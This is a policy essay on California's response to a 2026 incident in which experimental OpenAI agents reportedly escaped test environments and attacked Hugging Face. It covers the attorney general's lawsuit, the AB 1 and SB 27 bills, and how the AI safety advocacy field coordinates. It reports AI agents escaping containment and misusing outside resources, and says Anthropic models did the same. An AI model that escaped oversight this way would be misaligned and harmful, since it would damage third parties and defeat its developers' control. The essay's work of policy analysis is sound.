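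OpenAI deserves some credit for its openness about the July attack, but it could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face already knew. Incidents with no outside victim are a better test of voluntary disclosure, since only the company would know about them. According to Bonta, OpenAI does badly on this test, because it has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

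### Why did OpenAI ask for a stronger law?

On August 21 OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

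Both proposals address what went wrong in July. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of models they use internally, but it does not specify how closely they must watch a model that is still in training.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. One explanation for the reversal is that the attack changed its managers' minds. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports a less generous explanation from Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who pointed out that OpenAI can absorb the cost of such safeguards while some competitors may not be able to. OpenAI said that its new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain if its rivals had to pay for similar measures.

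This charge is plausible but weaker than it seems. The most expensive duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and companies of that size can afford to monitor their own tests. The charge would be much stronger if OpenAI had asked California to extend those duties to start-ups. According to the payoff table for two racing companies, a developer that sincerely prefers caution but is afraid of being cautious alone would also want its rivals to bear the same costs.

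Neither of OpenAI's two proposed additions would let an official enter the company, see its records or halt a test. OpenAI was asking for new duties in a law with weak enforcement, which is a fairly comfortable request for a large company.

### The 2026 auditing laws

While OpenAI was making its request, California's legislature was finishing two bills about who may check AI companies' work. Newsom signed both on September 9, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

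SB 813, by McNerney, creates a system for approving *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify such organisations by January 1, 2028. The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

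The two laws settle who counts as an auditor but don't require any frontier developer to hire one, so OpenAI could have ignored them if they had been in force in July. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, is therefore generous in presenting SB 813 as a clear message that California is taking the lead. The office had earlier described the system as voluntary, and CIO Dive notes that companies can already commission independent tests if they want them.

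They may still prove useful. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and may struggle to find qualified auditors, so a California register could help. If California later made audits compulsory, it would also have a supply of approved auditors.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements nationwide.

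### Did OpenAI break SB 53 in September?

Five days after the signing, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and then released its Astra models without publishing the assessments.

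If this is right, OpenAI may have broken two duties under SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework and to provide a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. A lawyer would want to know exactly what OpenAI had promised, whether the promise covered these models, and whether another document, such as a system card, contained the required information. Forlini's headline uses the suitably cautious words "may have violated".

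The allegation shows the law working partly as intended. Because SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, a small watchdog could compare the promise with the company's website and accuse it of breaking the law. But the watchdog can't take OpenAI to court, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The allegation remains unproven, and White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta's office was still monitoring developers' compliance with the act in early December.

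### What does the attorney general allege?

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that it controls. The complaint presents its facts "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase which means that the plaintiff thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. The main allegations are that OpenAI:

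- knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and did not behave predictably
- left out or removed safeguards while it trained and experimented with them
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources
- broke its own internal policies
- told the public and its customers that it tested models securely and monitored them well, which was misleading
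- obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages

Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". That wording matters legally because a developer has a decent excuse if its AI system did something nobody could have expected. If OpenAI put a dangerous model into a flawed test environment, the attack looks more like an ordinary industrial accident.

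Some of these allegations will be easier to prove than others. The figure of 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI, which also admitted that it learned of the attack from the victim. The claim about company culture is much vaguer. Testers often have good reason to remove safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do when it does not refuse. A court would do better to ask whether OpenAI made up for the missing safeguards by containing the tests more strictly.

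In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had notified the affected organisations, published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

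OpenAI has a point about being singled out. Anthropic's models also escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations that summer, and the European Commission has questioned both companies. But a prosecutor doesn't have to sue every company at once, and a company doesn't escape liability because its competitors had the same problem. Because the measures Pusateri listed came after the attack, they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people beforehand, though they might persuade a judge to order less.

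### The two legal claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which, despite its name, mostly covers how businesses treat the public. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. "Fraudulent" is easier to prove here than its ordinary meaning suggests, because the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. OpenAI's assurances about its secure test environments are the obvious target.

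The second claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. Californian officials have applied the idea more broadly before. Ten cities and counties used it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But a judge in Orange County rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers in 2021, so Bonta can't be sure of winning. OpenAI could argue that a few break-ins at particular organisations do not affect a whole community. Bonta argues that any system connected to the internet could be next.

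The state wants four main things from the court:

1. orders to make OpenAI change its practices and remove the danger
2. repayment of money that people and organisations lost because of those practices
3. any profits from the practices that Bonta considers risky
4. civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible

The penalties could be small or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe up to $2.5 billion. Neither count is certain, but Californian courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per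 violation.

### Why did Bonta use general law?

The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, which would have been a weak basis for the suit. Bonta could hardly sue OpenAI for failing to report an attack that the state had said was not reportable. SB 53's maximum penalty is also very small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the act does not let a judge order a company to test its models differently. Judges can issue such orders under the older laws, which do not require anyone to have died.

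SB 53 also doesn't give the attorney general the power to inspect a developer, so the subpoenas had to rest on other laws. If the complaint is accurate, they were only partly successful. In a lawsuit, however, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its employees to answer questions under oath. Even if the state loses, it may learn much more about those 80 incidents.

SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice can be unlawful because it breaks another law, so if Bonta's investigators concluded that the Midas Project was right, they could rely on a breach of SB 53.

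General law has serious disadvantages for controlling AI, though. It applies after the harm, and it leaves a judge with no technical background to decide what a safe test environment looks like. Other developers won't know what they have to do until the case ends, which could take years. Because Bonta quotes OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence against it, the next company that loses control of an agent may also decide to publish less. Compulsory reporting would largely remove this problem, because staying silent would then be illegal.

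### What would the December bills change?

At an October hearing, California lawmakers questioned executives and experts and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On December 7, the first day of the new session, they introduced several bills. Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring the two most important, AB 1 and SB 27.

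Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The table matches the two bills' main provisions to the gaps that the year's events exposed.

| Gap | Proposed remedy | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| The state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable | Count loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 | AB 1 |
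| Companies have 15 days to report most incidents | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger | AB 1 |
| The agents ran on experimental models, long before release | Assess catastrophic risks before internal use as well as before release | AB 1 |
| Officials depended on what OpenAI chose to tell them | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers, and emergency orders to disclose information | AB 1 |
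| SB 53 lets no official halt dangerous work | Emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release | AB 1 |
| Few employees have whistleblower protection | Stronger protection | AB 1 |
| Outsiders can't see how much effort goes into safety | Monthly reports on how a company divides its computing power, with independent verification | SB 27 |
| Competition discourages companies from slowing down alone | Limits on computing power for frontier research, and delays before new models can help with it | SB 27 |
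| Companies under pressure neglect safety work | A minimum share of computing power for reducing risks | SB 27 |

The evaluators are the biggest change in AB 1. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent auditors stationed inside the companies. The state would assign them, so a company could not dismiss them over a finding it disliked, whereas Anthropic could dismiss METR under their voluntary arrangement.

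The new deadlines would probably have helped Hugging Face less than they appear to. OpenAI says it discovered the loss of control days later, so even a report within an hour of discovery would have come too late to stop the attack, though it could have warned the next target. To prevent the first attack, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring, as it acknowledged in its August request, or a proper risk assessment before it let the agents run.

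A broader definition of an incident could also produce many reports. If all of OpenAI's 80 losses of control counted, OpenAI alone would have filed more than 80 reports, and the Office of Emergency Services would need people who could tell the alarming ones from the trivial. AB 1 appears to anticipate this. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of both bills, lists a section on a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

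AB 1 would also cover more companies, as Washenko (2026) points out in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research, instead of one with revenue above $500 million. Using spending as the test makes sense because a well-funded company can build a dangerous model years before it has many customers. The change also revives the worry about burdens on OpenAI's smaller rivals, although a company with $100 million to spend on research is not a small start-up.

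### Can a state slow AI research down?

SB 27 is much more ambitious. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) refers to its "speed limits". The bill is motivated by concern about recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack alone would not justify speed limits, since a company can secure its tests without doing less research. Becker argues that the race between companies is outpacing the safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of the bill, said that basic safety practices exist but companies are unwilling to adopt them and risk falling behind.

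Limits that bind every developer could solve this problem in principle, but much depends on how the state sets them. Suppose it let each company use at most 40% of its computing power for frontier research. A company with 1,000 units could use 400. If it built data centres to reach 2,000 units and used most of the new capacity to serve customers, it could double its research to 800 units without breaking the rule. A rival with 300 units would have to stop at 120. The limit would favour whoever had the most customers. Companies would also argue about which work counted as research.

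According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes AB 1 but has doubts about SB 27 because it uses fractional limits. The bill may also allow direct limits on how fast models improve. These would be harder to avoid, but someone would have to measure the improvement, which evaluators already struggle to do.

Mowshowitz supports both bills, but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also supports both, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that Google will. Wolfe and Nanda are individual employees, and their employers may take a different position when the bills reach a vote. Mowshowitz expects the usual complaint that such laws protect the leading companies, and replies that the restrictions would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is largely true of AB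 1, but for SB 27 it depends on the limits the state chooses.

Two more bills, SB 11 and SB 13, came out the same day. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI. KTVU reports that the package also includes safety standards and plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency.

### Did the attack produce the bills?

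The link between the attack and AB 1 is well documented. Bauer-Kahan's office cites the attack by name as a reason for the bill, and the wider reporting duty is plainly a response to it. But most of the bill's other ideas are older. SB 1047 included both outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and legislators dropped audits from SB 53 after companies objected. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, had good reason to try again and behaved much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs.

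Other events also helped. Mowshowitz notes that the two bills implement recommendations from a report Newsom's administration published in November, and go further in places. The midterm elections and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models came in the same month. Fears about automated research influenced SB 27 in particular at least as much as anything that happened at Hugging Face.

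The bills face a tight timetable. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he is very uncertain. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. A faster start would need a two-thirds majority, which moderate Democrats might be reluctant to provide because the law could suspend the training of a Californian company's best model. Newsom will have left office by then, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto the bill.

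## Is AI safety work poorly coordinated, and would more coordination help?

Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 and then two of the bills that followed the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that at least some safety groups coordinate quite well. People in the field often complain that it is badly coordinated all the same. They mean at least four different things:

- Too few people work on *advocacy*, meaning efforts to persuade officials, compared with research.
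- Researchers publish good proposals that nobody turns into a bill or takes to a legislator.
- Groups make competing requests, so officials find it easy to ignore them all.
- Companies and countries repeat one another's safety work, or weaken their own rules to get ahead.

Two advocates have argued most of this at length. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group in Washington, made the complaints about advocacy and neglected proposals in 2025. The head of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, added complaints about competing requests and duplicated work in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). They make a good case that the field needed more advocates, but a much weaker one for a single shared request.

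### Are there too few advocates?

The CeSIA essay repeats Green-Lowe's estimate that AI governance in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorting people mostly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. Managers and support staff were split between the two groups according to what their organisation did. Green-Lowe excluded technical researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and people who recruit for the field.

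Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names, partly because some organisations don't want to be known for working on AI risk. Outsiders therefore can't check how the names were sorted, but they can change the definition of an advocate and redo the calculation.

| Who counts as an advocate | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's definition | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
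| The same, plus CAIP's ten staff | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| The same, plus a tenth of all researchers' time | 182.25 | 86 | 2.1 |
| Only half of Green-Lowe's advocates | 202.5 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

Green-Lowe left out CAIP's staff because the group was running out of money and expected to lose them. Green-Lowe also guessed that researchers might spend a tenth of their time briefing officials. The half in the bottom row is an invented figure to allow for the press officers and support staff in the total who may never meet a legislator.

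Researchers outnumber advocates by at least two to one under all of these definitions, so the imbalance was probably real in 2025. It may have shrunk since then, because super PACs that favour stronger AI rules spent heavily on the 2026 elections. CeSIA's head replies that those campaigns target voters and rarely reach the few hundred officials who matter most.

But we can't tell from a ratio what the right balance is. Halving the number of researchers would lower the ratio to 1.8 without making officials any better informed.

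Green-Lowe's argument that the balance between research and advocacy is wrong depends on a simple model in which the value of the field's work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If Q rises in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, the present split of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates gives roughly 11,300. An even split of the same people would give about 16,700, almost half as much again. CeSIA's head suggests that three advocates per researcher might be better still, but on this formula that would give 12,500, only about 11% more than the present split.

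Nobody has measured whether quality and power grow in this way. Green-Lowe believes researchers have already done most of the work that advocates need. If so, another researcher adds little and the field should have even more advocates. But it should have fewer if advocates soon run out of officials who will meet them.

A more useful measure would be what one extra advocate achieves. The CeSIA essay describes how Samuel Buteau, working alone on Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed a public statement, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. This is impressive for one person, but hearings don't themselves create laws, and an essay in favour of advocacy would naturally feature a success. CeSIA also does this kind of work itself, as its head acknowledges.

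The field is also small compared with its opponents. The essay cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### Does research have to come first?

Some people defend the present balance by arguing that legislators can't write sound rules until researchers have worked out what is safe. In an essay, CeSIA's head replies that companies aren't applying the precautions they already know about, and quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the problem.

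It also cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, of the chance that AI systems take over. Greenblatt first estimated about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% with a strong international agreement. He has since raised the lower figure to about 19%, which means the agreement would reduce the risk by 58% rather than 84%. That is still a large benefit if the estimates are anywhere near right, but they are one person's judgement, and the size of the revision suggests that researchers still have a lot to learn.

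Legislators can protect whistleblowers or require incident reports without solving any scientific problem, but a limit on how fast AI may improve needs more research because evaluators still struggle to measure that improvement. The essay also reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that hasty action could lock in bad rules, which is a reasonable worry about a numerical limit but a much weaker one about whistleblower protections.

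### How often did UN submissions mention loss of control?

CeSIA used another count to argue that even organisations interested in AI governance avoid the subject of catastrophe. It searched for exact words in 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new international forum, and found "takeover" in only one.

An exact search misses anyone who describes the same danger in other words. A reader of the essay had an AI model check every submission for loss of control and similar concerns, and it found 108 that raised them. CeSIA's head replied that losing control of an AI system is not the same as human extinction, and rechecked 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals. With an AI model's help, CeSIA's head judged that about nine of these described a threat to humanity's existence.

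| What counts as a mention | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The word "takeover" | 1 | 0.07% |
| A threat to humanity's existence | About 9 | 0.6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 64 | 4% |
| Loss of control or a similar concern | 108 | 7% |
| The word "cyber" | 518 | 34% |

The best of these figures for loss of control is 7%, about a hundred times the share that mentions "takeover". It could still be wrong, because nobody reports having checked all of the model's decisions by hand.

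There is also no obviously correct share. The consultation was about AI governance in general, and an organisation that works on AI in schools, for example, has no particular reason to discuss extinction. Some submissions came from bodies that aren't campaign groups, including the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute, which both raised loss of control. The count shows that the subject got little attention in this consultation, but it doesn't show that anyone was hiding their real views.

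The essay's better evidence of self-censorship comes from CeSIA's own history. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website, which made it look more institutional, and its head now considers the removal a mistake.

### Who promotes a proposal after publication?

In 2025, Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies. Researchers had suggested all of them, some several years earlier, but as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had worked out the details and taken them to someone who could adopt them. One was compulsory insurance for AI developers, but nobody had settled how much insurance a company would need or which harms it would cover. Another was an emergency hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents, which would need staff, authority and a plan for what to do if the other side did not pick up.

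Green-Lowe wanted researchers to write the bill themselves, or at least specify which department would do what, and with how many staff. Drafting can reveal problems that a literature review would miss. When CAIP wrote its own model law, it had to choose a government body to run the new system, and learned from staff at NIST, the federal standards agency, that NIST did not want to enforce anything.

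Some of the orphaned ideas may not be worth pursuing. One reader of the list thought only three of the eleven were both clearly good and important, and worried that insurance, for example, might make developers more careless. Green-Lowe agreed that most ideas should fail, but objected that the field spends far more time producing ideas than drafting the best of them.

At least one of the eleven ideas has since found a promoter. Researchers had long proposed that governments track large clusters of computing power. California's SB 27, which has the support of a senator and sponsors, would make companies report how they divide their computing power, though this covers only part of the original idea.

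Most of the field's big donors declined to fund CAIP. Green-Lowe blamed the donors' backgrounds, after counting the equivalent of 19 researchers and only five political experts among the staff of five grant-makers. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in this explanation, and the donors may have had good reasons that they did not publish. But the dispute points to a danger of central coordination. A field that depends on a handful of donors is already fairly centralised, and if those donors share a blind spot, everyone they fund may share it.

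New money could help. Ten foundations have promised to spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. But their interests include the arts, education, labour and democracy as well as security, so much of the money may go to AI work other than safety.

### Should everyone ask for the same thing?

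In an essay, CeSIA's head argues that industry lobbyists have an easier job because they all want less regulation, whereas safety advocates come to international summits as "scattered voices". The essay's proposal is that advocates unite behind one request, which could be a set of red lines or an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Which request they choose may matter less than whether they agree on one.

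Industry is less united than this suggests. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the campaign against audits in Illinois.

The essay's model is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which persuaded hundreds of organisations to demand a ban. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning the weapons, and the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize. But no nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty. A united campaign can evidently get a demand onto the agenda and even into international law, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same defect.

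AI campaigners have also reached a broad agreement. In March 2026 conservative, progressive, religious and labour groups published a declaration on "pro-human" AI (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that its backers included Steve Bannon and that it contains 34 principles, including keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. Such a mixed group is hard to dismiss as partisan. But a coalition can keep its members happy by adding more principles, and legislators can't do much with 34 of them until somebody picks a few and drafts a bill.

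Groups with much more in common have also failed to agree. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by around ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed the 2025 call for red lines. The submission referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but did not name any, because its drafters feared that officials who doubted one risk would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA argued for naming the risks, hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA's head still calls the others' decision "a defensible bet".

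This split may have done no harm. The consultation received a cautious text that might help gain access to policymakers and a blunt one that explained the danger. If the groups had insisted on unity, the consultation would have received only one of these.

Variety also protects against choosing the wrong request. Suppose five groups each promote a different bill, and each bill has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), so uniting behind a single bill is better only if it raises that bill's chance above 41%. If thin support gave each bill only a 2% chance, uniting would be much more attractive, because it would only have to raise one bill's chance above about 10%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that all five bills are equally good. If the groups united behind a harmful bill, passing it would be worse than passing nothing.

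A united front can also look manufactured, and people often raise the same objection to building a mass movement. CeSIA's head says that officials are persuaded when several people push for the same thing independently. Endorsements are weaker evidence if one organisation has arranged them all. The Future of Life Institute has organised several of the field's joint statements, and its chair helped coordinate the March declaration. An official who noticed this might treat all the endorsers as one voice. That would be unfair to Bannon and the unions, who are not known for following AI researchers' instructions.

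Some disagreements are about aims, and better communication won't remove them. A group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence can't simply adopt the programme of one that wants better audits, and groups concerned with AI's present harms have other priorities. Green-Lowe tried to improve coordination among American advocates and found that this helped somewhat. But telling groups what the others were doing did not make them drop their own plans, because they had different donors and principles.

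A division of labour asks less of them. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests three lines of work for times when politicians have lost interest:

- making better arguments for AI safety, to officials or the public
- designing policies that reduce AI risks and also serve some other aim that a government already has
- preparing detailed proposals for the moment when interest returns

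Whittlestone thinks no single organisation could do all of this, but several could if they coordinated. They would have to know who was doing what, but would not all have to make the same request. Sharing that knowledge seems a better goal for coordination than unity.

### What have coordinating bodies produced?

Frontier developers coordinate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum's mission is to identify best practices, support scientific progress and help members share information. It has published technical reports on safety frameworks and runs a fund for safety research.

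The Frontier Model Forum's most practical achievement is probably an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* explains that they can share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards. The exchange is voluntary, and the Forum distinguishes it from incident reporting, which is a formal notification.

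Outsiders can't easily judge how well this information sharing works, because companies have good reason to keep it confidential. It could not have done much to prevent the attack in July 2026. Hugging Face was not one of the six members, and OpenAI could not have warned anyone that it had lost control of its agents, because it did not know.

Members may also be wasting effort on duplicate work. CeSIA's head gives the example of *constitutional classifiers*, filters trained on written rules to block dangerous requests and answers. More than a year after researchers published the technique, no ready-made version existed, so a small team at each company might be building the same thing. A shared version would help smaller developers most, but an attacker who learned to beat it could beat it everywhere it was used. Some duplication is useful in testing, because a second team can catch the first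 team's mistakes.

Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members run joint tests to compare their methods. In the first test, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Comparing methods is valuable because a company could otherwise dismiss a worrying result from one country by pointing to a better one from another.

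But the network has no power over companies, and shared test methods don't stop countries from undercutting each other. France and Germany, for example, which had developers of their own to protect, tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. Whittlestone recalls Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris summit in 2025, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

Campaigners have a newer body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced on September 15, 2026. Its five areas of work include coordinating policy at state, federal and international level and testing which messages move people to act. The Future of Life Institute is on its steering committee. In early December the coalition was less than three months old, too soon to expect much. Its members range from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, to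 a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so they may find it easier to share research on messages than to agree on a bill.

### When does competition law forbid cooperation?

Companies could escape the race described by the payoff table by agreeing to be cautious together, but such an agreement could conflict with competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict competition. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. European law has a similar ban but exempts agreements whose benefits consumers share.

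Competing companies can usually share a warning about a security flaw or develop a common test with little antitrust risk, particularly if each remains free to decide what to sell. An agreement among the leading companies to delay their next models by six months would be far riskier, because it would look like a cartel limiting output.

Good intentions may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said that was a question for Congress.

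Antitrust law is strict partly because rivals have used cooperation to avoid making their products cleaner. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that set a joint safety standard could likewise agree on one low enough to suit them all.

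One of Green-Lowe's orphaned policies addresses this problem. The government would promise in writing not to prosecute AI developers for meeting to discuss minimum safety standards. Green-Lowe doubts that companies are very afraid of prosecution, but thinks the law gives executives a convenient excuse to reject such talks. The promise would remove that excuse, but it would not necessarily stop private lawsuits or bind authorities abroad, so companies might still want a statute.

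Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by asking a legislature to impose the same limit on all of them. The US Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from competition law since 1961, even when the lobbyists hope to harm their rivals. Frontier developers that want to slow down together would be much safer legally if they campaigned for a bill like SB 27 than if they agreed on a pace among themselves.
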